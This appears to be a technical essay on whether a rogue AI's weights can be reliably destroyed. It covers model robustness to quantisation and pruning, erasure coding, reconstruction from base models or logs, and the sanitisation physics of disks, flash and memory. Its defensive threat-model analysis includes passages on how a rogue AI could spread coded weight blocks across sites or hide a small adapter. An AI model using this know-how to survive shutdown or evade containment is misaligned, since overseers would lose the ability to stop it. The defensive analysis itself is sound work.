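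Simple rounding won't make a model much smaller at the same accuracy. The quantiser in *WaterSIC* (2026) comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the theoretical limit, and Ordentlich and Polyanskiy find in *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026) that an adapted version of GPTQ, a widely used method, comes within about 0.1 bits of WaterSIC on Llama 3 8B. Both results concern the error in each layer's output when the rounding is fairly fine, so they don't rule out a smaller model that reaches the same answers in another way. Files can also shrink without further rounding. Rounded weights bunch around zero, and the method in *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding* (2025) saves space by giving common values shorter codes.

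The number of bits needed to rebuild a model depends on what the recoverer wants from it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates, from models with up to 1.5 billion weights, that GPT-family models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites a lower estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, which falls to about 0.7 when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. Models store half as many bits per weight when the knowledge appeared only 100 times in training rather than 1,000. *Saying, Not Knowing* also finds that small, heavily quantised models still write rare words that they can no longer define. Fluent text therefore needs fewer bits than obscure facts, so a damaged model may sound normal after losing the specialist knowledge that made it valuable or dangerous.

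### Losing whole parts of a network

Quantisation reduces the precision of every weight, whereas smashing a drive is more likely to destroy some weights entirely and leave the rest intact. The closest experiments to this kind of loss come from pruning, in which engineers remove parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. Pruning results make recovery look easier than it would be after a drive is smashed, because the engineers choose what to remove while they still have the intact model to test.

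Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many small sub-networks ("experts") and uses only a few of them for each token. These models can tolerate the loss of carefully chosen parts. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) finds that OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models match their original scores after losing about half their experts. In *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-30B scored 61.4% on a coding test with 96 of its 128 experts per layer, against 60.6% for the full model. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports results for removing individual neurons within experts, rather than whole experts. Six models kept 91% to 98% of their performance after losing a quarter of these neurons. After losing half, four of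 the models kept 83% to 88%, and the other two kept 61% and 66%.

The damage depends heavily on which parts of the model are lost. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) compares several ways of choosing which half of the experts to drop. In one comparison, the average test score was 43.9 with the best method, but only 20.0 when experts were chosen by how often the model used them. Bombing or shredding the hardware would be no more selective than the usage-based method.

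Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, tested about 53,000 pruned versions of four models, removing every possible combination of up to six groups of layers (up to four in the largest model). In each model they found three to five critical groups, usually near the start, each of which more than doubled perplexity when removed alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, 3 of the 16 groups were critical. Damage that removed six groups at random would have about a 21% chance of missing all three.

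Su and colleagues also tried a repair that needs little compute, replacing a run of missing layers with a single linear map (multiplication by one matrix). Without the repair, the best choice of six groups to remove from Llama raised its perplexity from 13.7 to 84.2. When they used the repair and chose the groups to suit it, perplexity rose only to 35.1. Someone with only the surviving layers could not copy this directly, because they fitted the map to the internal signals of the intact model. That person would need recordings of those signals, or would have to train the replacement on ordinary text.

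Random loss followed by further training is closer to the situation of someone trying to rebuild a model. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) removed layers from Llama 3 8B, by careful selection or at random, and then fine-tuned what was left. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With a quarter of the layers gone, the best selection reached 60.5 after fine-tuning, and random removal was competitive with it. With half gone, the best selection scored 42.2 and random removal 20.5. With three-quarters gone, the scores were 12.2 and 9.4. The intact model's scores on eight tests in the paper work out at roughly 55 on this scale, which is below 60.5, so the fine-tuning probably taught the model something about the tests as well as repairing it. The team also used test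 results to decide when to stop fine-tuning, which somewhat inflates all the repaired scores.

*FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) finds that pruned models regain some knowledge after fine-tuning but still tend to repeat the same words and phrases.

A loss during training can be easier to repair. In *All is Not Lost*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) trained models of up to 1.5 billion weights across several simulated machines, each holding a block of consecutive layers, and made the machines fail at random. Their method, CheckFree, fills a lost block with a weighted average of the blocks on either side, and training continues. For the largest model, which had 24 layers in six blocks, they set a 16% chance of a block failing each hour. After 30,000 training steps, the model's perplexity on web text was 17.59, compared with 16.07 with no failures. An improved version of CheckFree brought it to 17.07. The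 method fails when two neighbouring blocks are lost together, and the basic version cannot replace the first or last block.

CheckFree never recovers the exact weights, and the finished model has very different ones. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the new layers learn from the training text and the surviving layers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that someone rebuilding a model can restore its function after partial loss, if suitable training data and enough chips also survive.

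### Ruined output from a nearly intact file

Some models stop working after losing a tiny fraction of their weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting a few of OLMo-7B's 7 billion weights to zero raised its perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024. Its score on a multiple-choice science test fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%, perhaps because picking the least unlikely of four answers is much easier than writing text. Perplexity rose sharply in all five models for which earlier work had located such "super weights". In five others, zeroing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect.

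*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025) reports that reversing the signs of just two weights made Qwen3-30B produce repetitive nonsense. A model with 30 billion weights has about 4.5 × 10^20 pairs of weights, so someone who knew that two signs had been reversed would need only about 69 bits of information to identify the damaged pair. The remaining hundreds of billions of bits are intact. They could also look for weights that seem out of place, or replace suspicious ones with values from an older checkpoint.

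Random errors usually degrade a model less than deliberate ones. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped a randomly chosen 3 in every 10,000 stored bits of OPT-125M, a small language model. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it went above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst. By the formula for unmarked flips, errors at this rate destroy at most 0.4% of the information, whether or not the model still works. A defender who loads a damaged model and sees gibberish therefore learns almost nothing about whether someone could repair it.

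### The same loss from a plain file and a coded one

The way a file is stored can matter as much as the amount lost. Suppose a 1 TB model fills 1,000 blocks of 1 GB, and each block independently has a 30% chance of being destroyed. About 700 blocks survive. If the model has 100 layers of ten blocks each, the chance of a given layer surviving whole is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so nearly every layer has gaps.

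The surviving 700 GB amounts to 5.6 bits per weight on average, well above the 2 bits at which compressed models still work, so the bit count alone cannot prove that this model is beyond recovery. But 70% of the weights have all eight bits, which is more than necessary, and the other 30% have none. Anyone rebuilding the model would have to fill in the missing weights by further training or from side information to get it working.

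An error-correcting code adds extra data calculated from the original, so that a computer can work out missing parts from those that survive. The simplest example stores two blocks, A and B, plus a third that records for each position whether the bits of A and B differ. Any two of the three blocks are enough to recover both A and B. Reed–Solomon codes extend this to more blocks, and could turn the model's 1,000 blocks into 2,000 calculated blocks, any 1,000 of which are enough to rebuild the whole file exactly. The 2,000 blocks take up 2 TB, the same as two plain copies.

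| Share of blocks destroyed at random | Weights readable, one plain copy | Weights readable, two plain copies | Weights readable, coded file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 91% | 100% |
| 45% | 55% | 80% | 100% |
| 55% | 45% | 70% | 0% |
| 70% | 30% | 51% | 0% |

The entries for the coded file at 45% and 55% are wrong only a few times in a million, when the number of surviving blocks falls on the other side of 1,000. They assume that the weights are random bits and that the file consists only of calculated blocks. Under these assumptions, a recoverer with fewer than 1,000 surviving blocks cannot determine even one of the original blocks. A code therefore protects the file completely up to a threshold of loss, but beyond that threshold it leaves the recoverer worse off than plain copies would.

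Even beyond the threshold, the recoverer may be close to success. At 55% destruction, about 900 coded blocks survive, which hold 900 GB of information about a 1,000 GB file. An old checkpoint or a related model could supply the missing 100 GB. Real weights also rarely use all their bits evenly. If the file's true entropy were well below 900 GB, the surviving blocks would probably fit only one plausible file, although finding it might take an infeasible amount of computation.

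To destroy a coded file, a defender has to reach more than half of its blocks, which a rogue AI could spread across many sites. Unlike coding, the natural redundancy of a neural network does not let anyone calculate the exact missing weights, but it may allow the model to keep working, less well, with pieces missing.

### What the recoverer already has

The information available to a recoverer splits into two parts:

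I(W;Y,S) = I(W;S) + I(W;Y|S).

I(W;S) is the information that the side information S provides about the weights W on its own, and I(W;Y|S) is what the remains Y add to it. Destroying disks reduces only what the remains add. If S already provides enough information about the weights, even perfect destruction of the disks achieves little.

The most useful side information is often a surviving base model, the general model that a developer fine-tuned to make a specialised one. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) notes that fine-tuned weights are rarely far from the base model's. *ZipLLM* (2025) compares the two files bit by bit and stores only the differences, which are enough to rebuild the fine-tuned model exactly from the base. Storing the differences approximately takes even less space. *Seeing Delta Parameters as JPEG Images* (2025) describes earlier methods that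 use one bit for each weight's difference, a sixteenth of the size of a model with 16-bit weights. *D-QRELO* (2026) gives the total storage for K fine-tuned versions of a model of size M as (1 + ρK) × M, where ρ is the compressed size of one difference as a fraction of the full model. At ρ = 1/16, the base and ten fine-tuned versions together take up about 1.6 times the space of the base alone.

Some fine-tuning methods make the difference smaller still. LoRA, a popular method, leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small set of added numbers called an adapter. In an experiment by Subramanian and colleagues, the adapter for OLMo-1B had 2.1 million numbers, 0.16% as many as the model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of 2.00 bits per adapter number on another small model, and notes that the true capacity may be higher. At the same ratio, the adapter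 for a trillion-weight model would have 1.6 billion numbers, which would take up 3.2 GB at 16 bits each but might contain only about 0.4 GB of information. If a rogue AI were a lightly fine-tuned version of a public model, everything that distinguishes it from that model could fit on a memory stick, and destroying copies of the base would be pointless unless the defenders could destroy all of them.

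Someone with the complete training data, the training program, the initial random values and an exact record of how the hardware behaved could in principle repeat the training and arrive at the same weights. H(W|S) would then be close to zero, so destroying every copy of the weights would remove almost no information, and the only obstacle to rebuilding the model would be the amount of computation required. Someone with most of the data but without the other items could train a new network with different weights and similar abilities. Surviving pieces of the old network might shorten that training, as they did for Blagoev and colleagues.

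Recorded outputs also leak information about the weights. In distillation, engineers train a new "student" model to imitate the answers of an existing one, and logs of past conversations can serve as the answers. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one recorded token reveals at most log2(100,000), or 16.6 bits. A trillion-weight model stored at 2 bits per weight contains 2 × 10^12 bits, so recovering them all would take at least 120 billion logged tokens, and really many more, because much of any text is predictable. But the student can learn language and general facts from public text, so the logs only have to supply what was distinctive about the original. Nobody knows how many tokens it would take to convey a rogue AI's goals, but it could be far fewer than 120 billion.

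### The "secure deletion" dispute

Supporters and critics of cryonics have argued about a similar question since the 2000s. In the blog post *You Only Live Twice*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that erasing a hard drive securely is harder than it looks. He claimed that a specialist with a scanning tunnelling microscope could tell a 0 written over a 0 from a 0 written over a 1, and that burning the drive was the only sure protection against all future technologies. He wrote that, by comparison, filling a body with antifreeze chemicals and cooling it slowly is "not a secure way to erase a person". Others extended the argument, reasoning that if information is hard to destroy on purpose in a medium with little redundancy, it should be even harder to destroy by accident in a brain, which has plenty.

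An early reader objected that the microscope might detect that various 1s and 0s had been at a given spot but not the order in which they were written, and that scanning one platter would take more than a year. Other critics pointed out that hard drives are an unfair example because engineers design them to hold data for years without power. A commenter in *Looking for opinions of people like Nick Bostrom or Anders Sandberg* noted that no future technology is likely to recover data from a memory chip left without power for months, even at very low temperatures. On this view, whether data persists depends on the storage technology. The same commenter called the argument an appeal to ignorance, because not being sure that freezing destroys a person is no reason to conclude that it doesn't.

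Both sides of the cryonics debate accept that revival depends on whether the brain's information survives, the test Merkle applies in *Will Cryonics Work?*. The sceptical post *Cryonics As Untested Medical Procedure* agrees that lost information cannot be recovered, but warns that ice crystals can wreck the connections between brain cells and that nobody should expect an untested procedure to work the first time.

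The channel model supports the critics' point about method. Whether enough redundancy survives to be useful depends on how the medium stores data and what the damage does. Ten copies of a fact in distant places will usually survive the loss of one place, but ten copies on the same square millimetre can be destroyed together. Losing just a few weights can harm OLMo-7B, which a general rule that redundant structures resist erasure would not have predicted. But the supporters are right that loss of function is poor evidence of erasure, since those few weights hold almost none of the model's information.

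The two sides also disagreed about whether a superintelligence could reconstruct the missing parts. Supporters compared the task to restoring a blurred photograph. Natural images follow patterns, so software can often infer details that look lost. Critics answered that software which sharpens a single low-resolution photo of a face invents a plausible face, and that intelligence cannot recover details absent from the picture. In terms of the inequality, patterns learned from other photos are side information about faces in general, which can rule out many faces but cannot identify the real one among those that remain.

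The critics' point is a serious objection to cryonics, because a person who hopes to be revived might not accept a plausible stranger with some of their memories as a substitute. It is less reassuring for someone trying to destroy an AI, because someone who wants to recover the model's abilities can fill the gaps with anything that works, even if the new weights don't match the old ones.

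## Disks, tape and flash storage after destruction

The way a drive stores its bits determines how much of the weights someone could recover from its remains. A treatment that completely erases a magnetic disk can leave all the data on a flash drive intact.

### Bits in magnetic grains

A hard disk contains a stack of aluminium or glass platters, each coated on both sides with a thin film of metal grains that behave like tiny magnets. To record a bit, a head flying a few nanometres above the surface magnetises a small patch of grains in one direction or the other. The drive reads the bit by sensing the patch's magnetic field as it passes under the head. A bit on a standard modern drive takes up 5 to 20 grains, according to Dušátko (2026) in *Magnetic media destruction question*, a thread on a cryptography mailing list. Tape works in much the same way, with magnetic particles in a coating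 on a long plastic ribbon, but its bits are far larger.

### Overwriting a disk

When software overwrites a file on a hard disk, the head magnetises the same patches again with new values. People have long worried that faint traces of the previous values remain. Crawford (2021) recounts in a newsletter that Venugopal Veeravalli connected a spectrum analyser to a magnetic read head for his 1987 master's thesis and, after a great deal of mathematics, could reconstruct the contents of an erased disk with some confidence.

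Peter Gutmann's 1996 paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory* made the worry that overwritten data could be recovered famous. Gutmann explained that a 1 written over an old 0 might read as 0.95, and a 1 written over an old 1 as 1.05. Someone with a precise enough instrument could subtract the signal expected from the new data and infer the old data from the difference. The drive's head also never follows exactly the same path twice, so thin strips of the old track can survive beside the new one. A magnetic force microscope, which maps a surface's magnetic field with a fine vibrating tip, might pick them up. Gutmann proposed 35 overwrites with different patterns to defeat such methods. Yudkowsky's warning about overwritten drives rests on the same idea.

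Gutmann (2009) later qualified his advice heavily in a mailing-list post, explaining that the paper dealt with drives from the early 1990s and before. The 35 passes cover every encoding method of the previous three decades, and any one drive uses only one method, so no drive ever needed all 35. He complains that people perform them as "a kind of voodoo incantation". For modern drives he recommends a few passes of random data, and he doubts that anyone could recover more than perhaps a single earlier layer.

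Gutmann argues that an adversary has almost no chance of finding the traces of a 10 KB secret among 80 GB of other erased traces, but this reassurance doesn't apply to AI models. A model's weights can fill much of a drive, so the adversary barely has to search for them, and can also tolerate many wrong bits.

Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested Gutmann's original claims in a December 2008 paper, which Forensics Wiki's *Recovering overwritten data* describes as an attempt to settle the controversy for good. They overwrote data on hard disks and examined the surfaces with a magnetic force microscope. In the most favourable case, a pristine drive that had held only one earlier recording, they identified old bits correctly about 92% of the time. On a drive that had been in ordinary use, they did so about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At 56% per bit, the chance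 of recovering a whole byte is under 1%, and the chance of recovering a whole document is effectively zero. They concluded that a single overwrite is enough.

That is a good argument about documents, but someone recovering weights doesn't need every byte to be right. Mutual information is a better measure of how much they can recover. By the formula for unmarked flips, 1 − h(p), readings that are right 56% of the time give about 0.01 bits per recorded bit, or 10 GB for a 1 TB model. A trillion-weight model takes up 125 GB even at one bit per weight, more than ten times as much, so those readings alone would probably not restore a working model. Readings that are right 92% of the time give 0.6 bits per recorded bit, or 600 GB, which might well be enough.

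The 92% figure came from older drives with much larger bits, and a second pass of random data would weaken any trace further. In *Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*, Wei, Grupp and colleagues (2011) wrote that nobody had publicly demonstrated bulk recovery from a hard disk after the usual overwriting, but that someone might have done it in secret. Bits on disks have become much smaller since then, which makes recovery even harder.

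Overwriting a disk requires a working drive and plenty of time. A 30 TB disk that writes 270 MB per second takes about 31 hours to overwrite once. Overwriting may also miss sectors that the drive has retired as faulty, and those sectors can still hold old data.

### Degaussing and heating

A degausser exposes the whole drive to a strong magnetic field, which overrides the recorded directions of the magnetic grains. It also wipes the factory-written marks that guide the head, so the drive can never work again. The field must exceed the medium's coercivity, the field strength needed to reverse its grains.

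Newer drives are harder to degauss. In heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR), a laser briefly heats each spot as the head writes to it, which lets manufacturers use grains whose magnetisation is very hard to reverse at room temperature. The degausser that Wei and colleagues used produced 14,000 gauss and could thoroughly sanitise the hard disks of 2011, but the iron-platinum grains in HAMR disks typically withstand fields more than twice as strong. Dušátko expects these drives to be hard to degauss. The US National Security Agency's sanitisation manual, *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026), has a separate section for HAMR drives.

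Heat can erase any magnetic medium. Above a material's Curie temperature, the motion of its atoms overcomes the forces that align their magnetic moments, and the grains stop being magnets. They become magnets again as the material cools, but each takes a random direction or follows any nearby field. Dušátko gives Curie temperatures of about 450 to 650 °C for standard drives and 700 to 750 °C for HAMR drives. His HAMR range looks too high, because the iron-platinum film in these drives has a Curie temperature of about 480 °C and the laser has to heat it close to that point at every write. A severe building fire can exceed all of these temperatures.

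Long heating at lower temperatures can also erase data. A grain has two preferred states with an energy barrier between them. The average time before heat flips it grows exponentially with the ratio of the barrier to kT. If that ratio is 60 at room temperature and the grain has a billion chances per second to flip, it keeps its state for an average of e^60/10^9 seconds, or more than three billion years. Doubling the absolute temperature, to about 330 °C, cuts the ratio to 30 and the average time to three hours. The real time would be shorter because the barrier falls as the film gets hotter.

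Tape is easier to randomise because its plastic ribbon melts at around 260 °C. The particles may still be magnetised, but the melted plastic no longer holds them in their original positions and directions.

However, heat has to reach the recording surface to destroy the data, and a drive that looks ruined may have stayed cool inside. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in February 2003, one of its hard disks held the results of an experiment on the viscosity of xenon. Searchers found the disk about six months later. Its plastic parts had melted, and its chips had burned or come loose. Jon Edwards, an engineer at the recovery firm Kroll Ontrack, cleaned the platters, mounted them in a new drive and read about 99% of the data. The experimenters published their results in 2008.

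The recovery was partly luck. The 340 MB drive was only half full, and its old operating system had kept the files together instead of scattering them, so the pits and scratches fell mostly on empty areas. Two other drives from the wreckage yielded nothing usable. Edwards's method would also be less likely to work today, because current disks pack bits thousands of times more densely. According to Forensics Wiki, manufacturers now exploit small differences between individual drives to increase density, which makes it much harder to read a platter without its own heads. The data is still on the platter, however.

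### Trapped charge, and the copies a flash drive hides

A flash cell is a transistor with an insulated layer that can trap electrons. The more electrons the layer holds, the higher the voltage needed to switch the transistor on, and the chip reads the cell by testing which voltage is enough. The simplest cells use two charge levels to store one bit, while many current cells use eight levels to store three bits or sixteen to store four.

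Erasing a single file from flash is difficult because the chip writes one page at a time but can only erase a whole block, which contained 64 to 256 pages in the chips that Wei and colleagues describe. Writing can only change 1s to 0s, and changing them back requires erasing the block. When a computer "overwrites" a file, the drive therefore writes the new version on fresh pages and updates its internal map. The old version stays where it was until the drive erases that block.

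The drives that Wei and colleagues studied had 6% to 25% more flash than their advertised capacity, and ordinary commands cannot directly address this spare flash. After saving 1,000 small files on one drive, they found up to 16 leftover copies of some files. A 4 TB drive with the same proportion of spare flash would have 240 GB to 1 TB of it, so at the upper end it could in principle retain a complete copy of a 1 TB model that the operating system cannot directly access.

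The team tested erasure by filling drives with a recognisable pattern, applying a method, taking the drives apart and reading the chips directly. Their reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they thought a simpler version would cost $200. Of 12 drives, eight reported that they supported the standard built-in erase command. One of these encrypted its data, so the team couldn't check it. Only four of the other seven erased reliably. Two more worked only if their firmware had recently restarted; otherwise they failed and correctly reported it. The last reported success but left all its data intact, and a computer could still open its files.

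Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but about 1 GB remained on one drive after twenty passes. Overwriting single files was much less effective. Wei and colleagues tried 13 published methods, and even the best left up to 4% of a file on the solid-state drives. On one drive, 79% to 87% of the deleted data survived 100 overwrites of the free space.

In 2011, a command that erases every block containing user data, including blocks the user can't reach, was only a draft standard, and none of the 12 drives supported it. Drives now commonly have such a command. Many also encrypt everything they store, so destroying the key makes the data unreadable. But newer drives still have spare blocks, and their firmware could have bugs like those in the older drives.

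Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, expect the number of such unmapped blocks to grow as denser cells become less reliable. They note that each erasure wears the flash, so a manufacturer that guarantees a chip for 1,000 erasures has a reason to erase old blocks rarely. They also warn that somebody who took over the drive's controller, which can locate the unmapped blocks, could reconnect them to the map and read old data without opening the device, possibly over a network. They argue that this attack is possible but don't demonstrate it. The possibility is still a reason not to rely on software deletion while a rogue AI or an accomplice can reach the drive.

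Even overwriting the right cells can leave traces of the data. Scrubbing adds charge to a page until every bit reads as 0. Ahn and Lee cite a 2020 study by Hasan that recovered part of the data from scrubbed cells. This is possible because cells that already held a 0 can end up with slightly different charges from cells that held a 1. Erasing the block works better. Based on conversations with industry, Wei and colleagues reported that one erasure may be enough for multi-level cells, which need tight control of the erased voltage.

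### Why magnets fail on flash, and what heat does

A magnetic field exerts no force on a stationary charge, so degaussing does not pull the electrons out of flash cells. A changing field does induce currents in a chip's metal layers, which might damage the circuits. Wei and colleagues tested this by degaussing seven flash chips, and all seven kept their data.

A degaussed solid-state drive may still be fully readable. Hard disks can also contain flash, for instance as a fast cache. Degaussing does not work on the flash in these hybrid devices, according to a summary of the US sanitisation guide by BitRaser, a vendor of erasure software.

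Heating flash is more effective, because it helps trapped electrons escape through the insulation. The rate of loss is roughly proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is the energy an electron needs to escape. Engineers often use 1.1 electronvolts for E, which means a day at 100 °C drains as much charge as about 15 years at 25 °C, and a minute at 250 °C drains as much as about 190 years at 25 °C.

Forensic laboratories encounter this effect when a device is too badly damaged to switch on. They usually heat the circuit board until the solder melts, lift off the flash chip and read it separately. In *Improving the Reliability of Chip-Off Forensic Analysis of NAND Flash Memory Devices*, Fukami, Ghose and colleagues (2017) found that the heat could multiply the number of wrong bits by 100 or more, often leaving too many for the chip's error-correcting code to fix.

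However, much of the damage was repairable. Escaping electrons lower the voltages of many cells in a similar way, so a cell from the fifth level may now read as the fourth. The team used a built-in feature that reads the chip again with shifted thresholds, which recovered all the data from chips that had not seen heavy use. Moderate heat therefore shifts the voltages before it randomises them, and a chip that fails an ordinary read may still contain most of its data. To be confident of erasure, a defender needs much more heat than it takes to stop the chip from working. Silicon melts at 1,414 °C, which destroys the cells.

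### How much fits in a shred

Shredding is mainly fragmentation. One square inch is 645 square millimetres, so at one terabit per square inch a 2 mm square of disk surface holds

10^12 × 4/645 ≈ 6.2 × 10^9 bits,

or about 0.78 GB. The fragment has a second magnetic surface on the other side, which doubles this to 1.55 GB. A 1 TB model would fit on about 650 such fragments.

Flash is denser. In 2024, Samsung described a one-terabit chip that stores 28.5 gigabits per square millimetre. A 2 mm square of this chip holds 114 gigabits, or 14 GB, and the whole chip is only about nine times that size. Manufacturers stack up to 16 chips in one package. If a shredder cut straight down through a stack of 16 without shattering it, a 2 mm piece would contain 228 GB.

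| Medium | Data in a 2 mm square | Squares that hold 1 TB |
|---|---|---|
| LTO-9 tape (18 TB on about 1,035 metres) | 5.5 MB | about 180,000 |
| Hard disk, one surface | 0.78 GB | about 1,290 |
| Flash, one chip | 14 GB | about 70 |
| Flash, stack of 16 chips | 228 GB | 5 |

Drives rarely store a file in one place, so a single fragment would contain scattered parts of the weights mixed with other data. The blades would also probably crack the thin chips in a stack. The figures show how much data a fragment can hold, and someone trying to recover the weights would usually need many more fragments than the table lists.

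Cutting a platter destroys some of the data. Dušátko notes that it stresses and heats the grains near the edge, and may push some of them past the Curie temperature. If this randomised a strip 0.1 mm wide along every edge, a 2 mm square would still keep 81% of its data. The damaged strips would meet in the middle only if the pieces were no more than 0.2 mm across. Grinding to that size would randomise all the data rather than just fragment it, but a normal shredder leaves much larger pieces.

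Shredding also scatters the pieces. Gutmann (2026), posting in the same thread as Dušátko, imagines a skip with ten million nearly identical fragments, all badly damaged. Sorting them would be laborious, but losing their order removes little information. Ten million pieces can be arranged in 10,000,000! orders, so specifying the correct one takes log2(10,000,000!), or about 2.2 × 10^8 bits (27 MB). One fragment of platter holds more than 50 times as much. Most fragments would also carry clues to their position, because each track has several hundred guide marks that include the track's number. Near the middle of a platter, these marks are about half a millimetre apart.

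Borg (2026), another participant in the thread, compares rebuilding data from shredded media to assembling DNA sequences from short overlapping pieces, and suggests that files with several copies might be easier to rebuild. He was discussing T-7, a shredding grade for magnetic media that allows chips of up to 2.5 square millimetres. At one terabit per square inch, each surface of such a chip holds about half a gigabyte. Borg was replying to John Levine, who thought it implausible that anyone could recover data from pieces that small.

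Recovering data from a broken modern disk is difficult because the pieces are hard to read. Gutmann suspects that the signal on a modern platter may make sense only when the surface passes under a head at the right speed and a height of a few nanometres, which is impossible with a bent, rough-edged fragment. If so, the platter might have to be physically reconstructed first. He says he isn't sure of this. Dušátko thinks a magnetic force microscope can map the directions of the magnetic domains without spinning the disk, but only slowly.

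As a rough estimate, a microscope that could resolve every bit and took five minutes to map a square 10 micrometres across would need 40,000 maps, or 139 days, to cover one side of a 2 mm fragment. At that rate, one instrument would take about 490 years to read a terabyte, but 1,000 instruments could do it in six months. The real job would be harder, because the bits on current disks are only about 13 nanometres long, which is near the limit of what such microscopes can resolve. A state could still divide the work among many machines. Smaller particles would take more work to handle, but the bits inside them would not be scrambled.

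Cracks in a broken flash chip cut its wiring, so the surviving cells can't be read in the normal way, but they may still hold the charges that store the data. Courbon, Skorobogatov and Woods showed in 2016 that an electron microscope can read such charges directly. They ground chips down from the back until only a very thin insulating layer covered the cells, and could then tell 0s from 1s in the images. Their chips had features of 210 and 350 nanometres and a single layer of cells with two charge levels each. Modern storage chips have hundreds of layers and up to sixteen levels per cell, so anyone recovering the data would have to remove layer after layer without disturbing the charge in those below. No one has publicly done this. The 2016 result is evidence that breaking the wiring doesn't erase flash, but it doesn't prove that anyone can read a fragment of a modern chip.

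### What the American rules require

The current edition of the US government's general guide came out in September 2025, replacing the 2014 edition, and keeps the three methods "clear", "purge" and "destroy". Blancco, which sells erasure software, describes clearing as overwriting or similar treatment of every storage location a user can address. Clearing assumes an adversary who can use only the device's normal interface. The guide states that one overwrite is enough for some media, and it directs anyone who wants more assurance to purging or destruction rather than more passes.

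Purging and destruction are both meant to withstand an adversary with a state-of-the-art laboratory, but only purging leaves the medium usable. According to BitRaser, cryptographic erasure is the only method the guide accepts for virtual storage, such as a disk rented from a cloud provider. This may apply to a developer whose weights are in someone else's data centre.

The new edition now gives technical instructions only for cryptographic erasure. For other techniques, it refers readers to the industry standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard approved by their own organisation, according to NIST (2025), the standards institute that publishes it. IEEE 2883, published in 2022, dropped shredding and pulverising as accepted methods of destruction but kept melting and incineration. That was a sensible change, given how much data a shred can hold. Chandramouli and Hibbard also added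 guidance on how far to trust a vendor's own implementation of clearing and purging, the weakness that the 2011 experiment had exposed.

The NSA's rules cover classified devices, so they are presumably meant to protect data from a foreign intelligence service that can keep the debris for years. An older edition of the NSA manual required users to remove a hard disk's identifying labels and degauss it with an approved machine, and strongly recommended deforming the platters afterwards. The agency has long specified that solid-state devices be reduced to particles with edges of about 2 mm. Such a particle can hold gigabytes, so this standard is much more reassuring against present laboratories than against future ones.

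The NSA's list of approved hard-drive destroyers, as quoted by the destruction-equipment maker SEM, warns that these machines do not sanitise magnetic or solid-state storage on their own. Users may rely on them without degaussing only in extreme emergencies. The agency evidently regards crushing as an addition to randomisation, which is the right priority for a defender who wants permanent erasure. But an escape by a rogue AI is the kind of emergency in which people may have time only to crush the drives.

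### Facing a much better laboratory

Shredding looks much worse against the recoverer Merkle imagined, who can examine single atoms. The grains on each piece of a platter still point the way the head left them, and such a recoverer could map them despite bends and burrs. The same goes for a drive with a bullet hole, a smashed controller or burned-out electronics. Gutmann disposes of old drives by punching through the chips on the circuit board and denting the top platter, which takes a couple of minutes. He says he only wants to deter a curious stranger who might find the drive in the rubbish.

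Shredded flash is a little safer in the long run, because its charge leaks away. But this can take decades at room temperature and much longer in a freezer. A recoverer could copy the charges as soon as suitable equipment existed, so the defender can't count on the data disappearing first.

Overwritten disks are harder to judge. A grain that has flipped keeps no magnetic record of its earlier direction, so old data can survive only in grains that the new field failed to flip, mostly at the edges of the track. If 5% of grains resisted each pass independently, three passes would leave only one old grain in 8,000, but the same grains might resist every time or lie where the head never quite reaches. A better microscope could find those grains, so degaussing or heat, which can reach the whole surface, is more dependable than further overwriting. However, a degausser that is too weak for a HAMR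 disk may stop the drive from working while leaving many of the grains unchanged.

A disk that has been entirely above its Curie temperature should be safe even from Merkle's recoverer. The data was stored in the magnetic directions of the grains, which were reset as the disk cooled, so it is lost even though the atoms may all be in their old places. To work out the earlier directions, a recoverer would need a record of the heat that passed through the film, and most of that heat has left. Flash that has been hot enough for long enough to lose its trapped charge should be similarly safe. Repeated writing slightly damages the insulation around a cell, so a very fine examination might show which cells had been used most, but this reveals little about the last value stored in each.

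Melting also mixes the material, which destroys even the order of the cells or grains. With a large batch of drives, the hardest part is heating them evenly, because one stack of flash chips that stays cool in the middle of a pile can retain more than a terabyte of data.

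## Working memory after the power is cut

Unlike disks, tape and flash, the memory that a model uses while it runs loses its contents once the power goes off. How long this takes depends on the kind of memory and, above all, its temperature.

### Cells that leak

Most working memory is dynamic random-access memory (DRAM). Each cell stores one bit as the presence or absence of charge on a tiny capacitor, which is accessed through a transistor. A full cell holds only tens of thousands of electrons, and they leak away even when the transistor is switched off. The memory controller therefore has to refresh every cell regularly by reading its value and writing it back before the charge fades.

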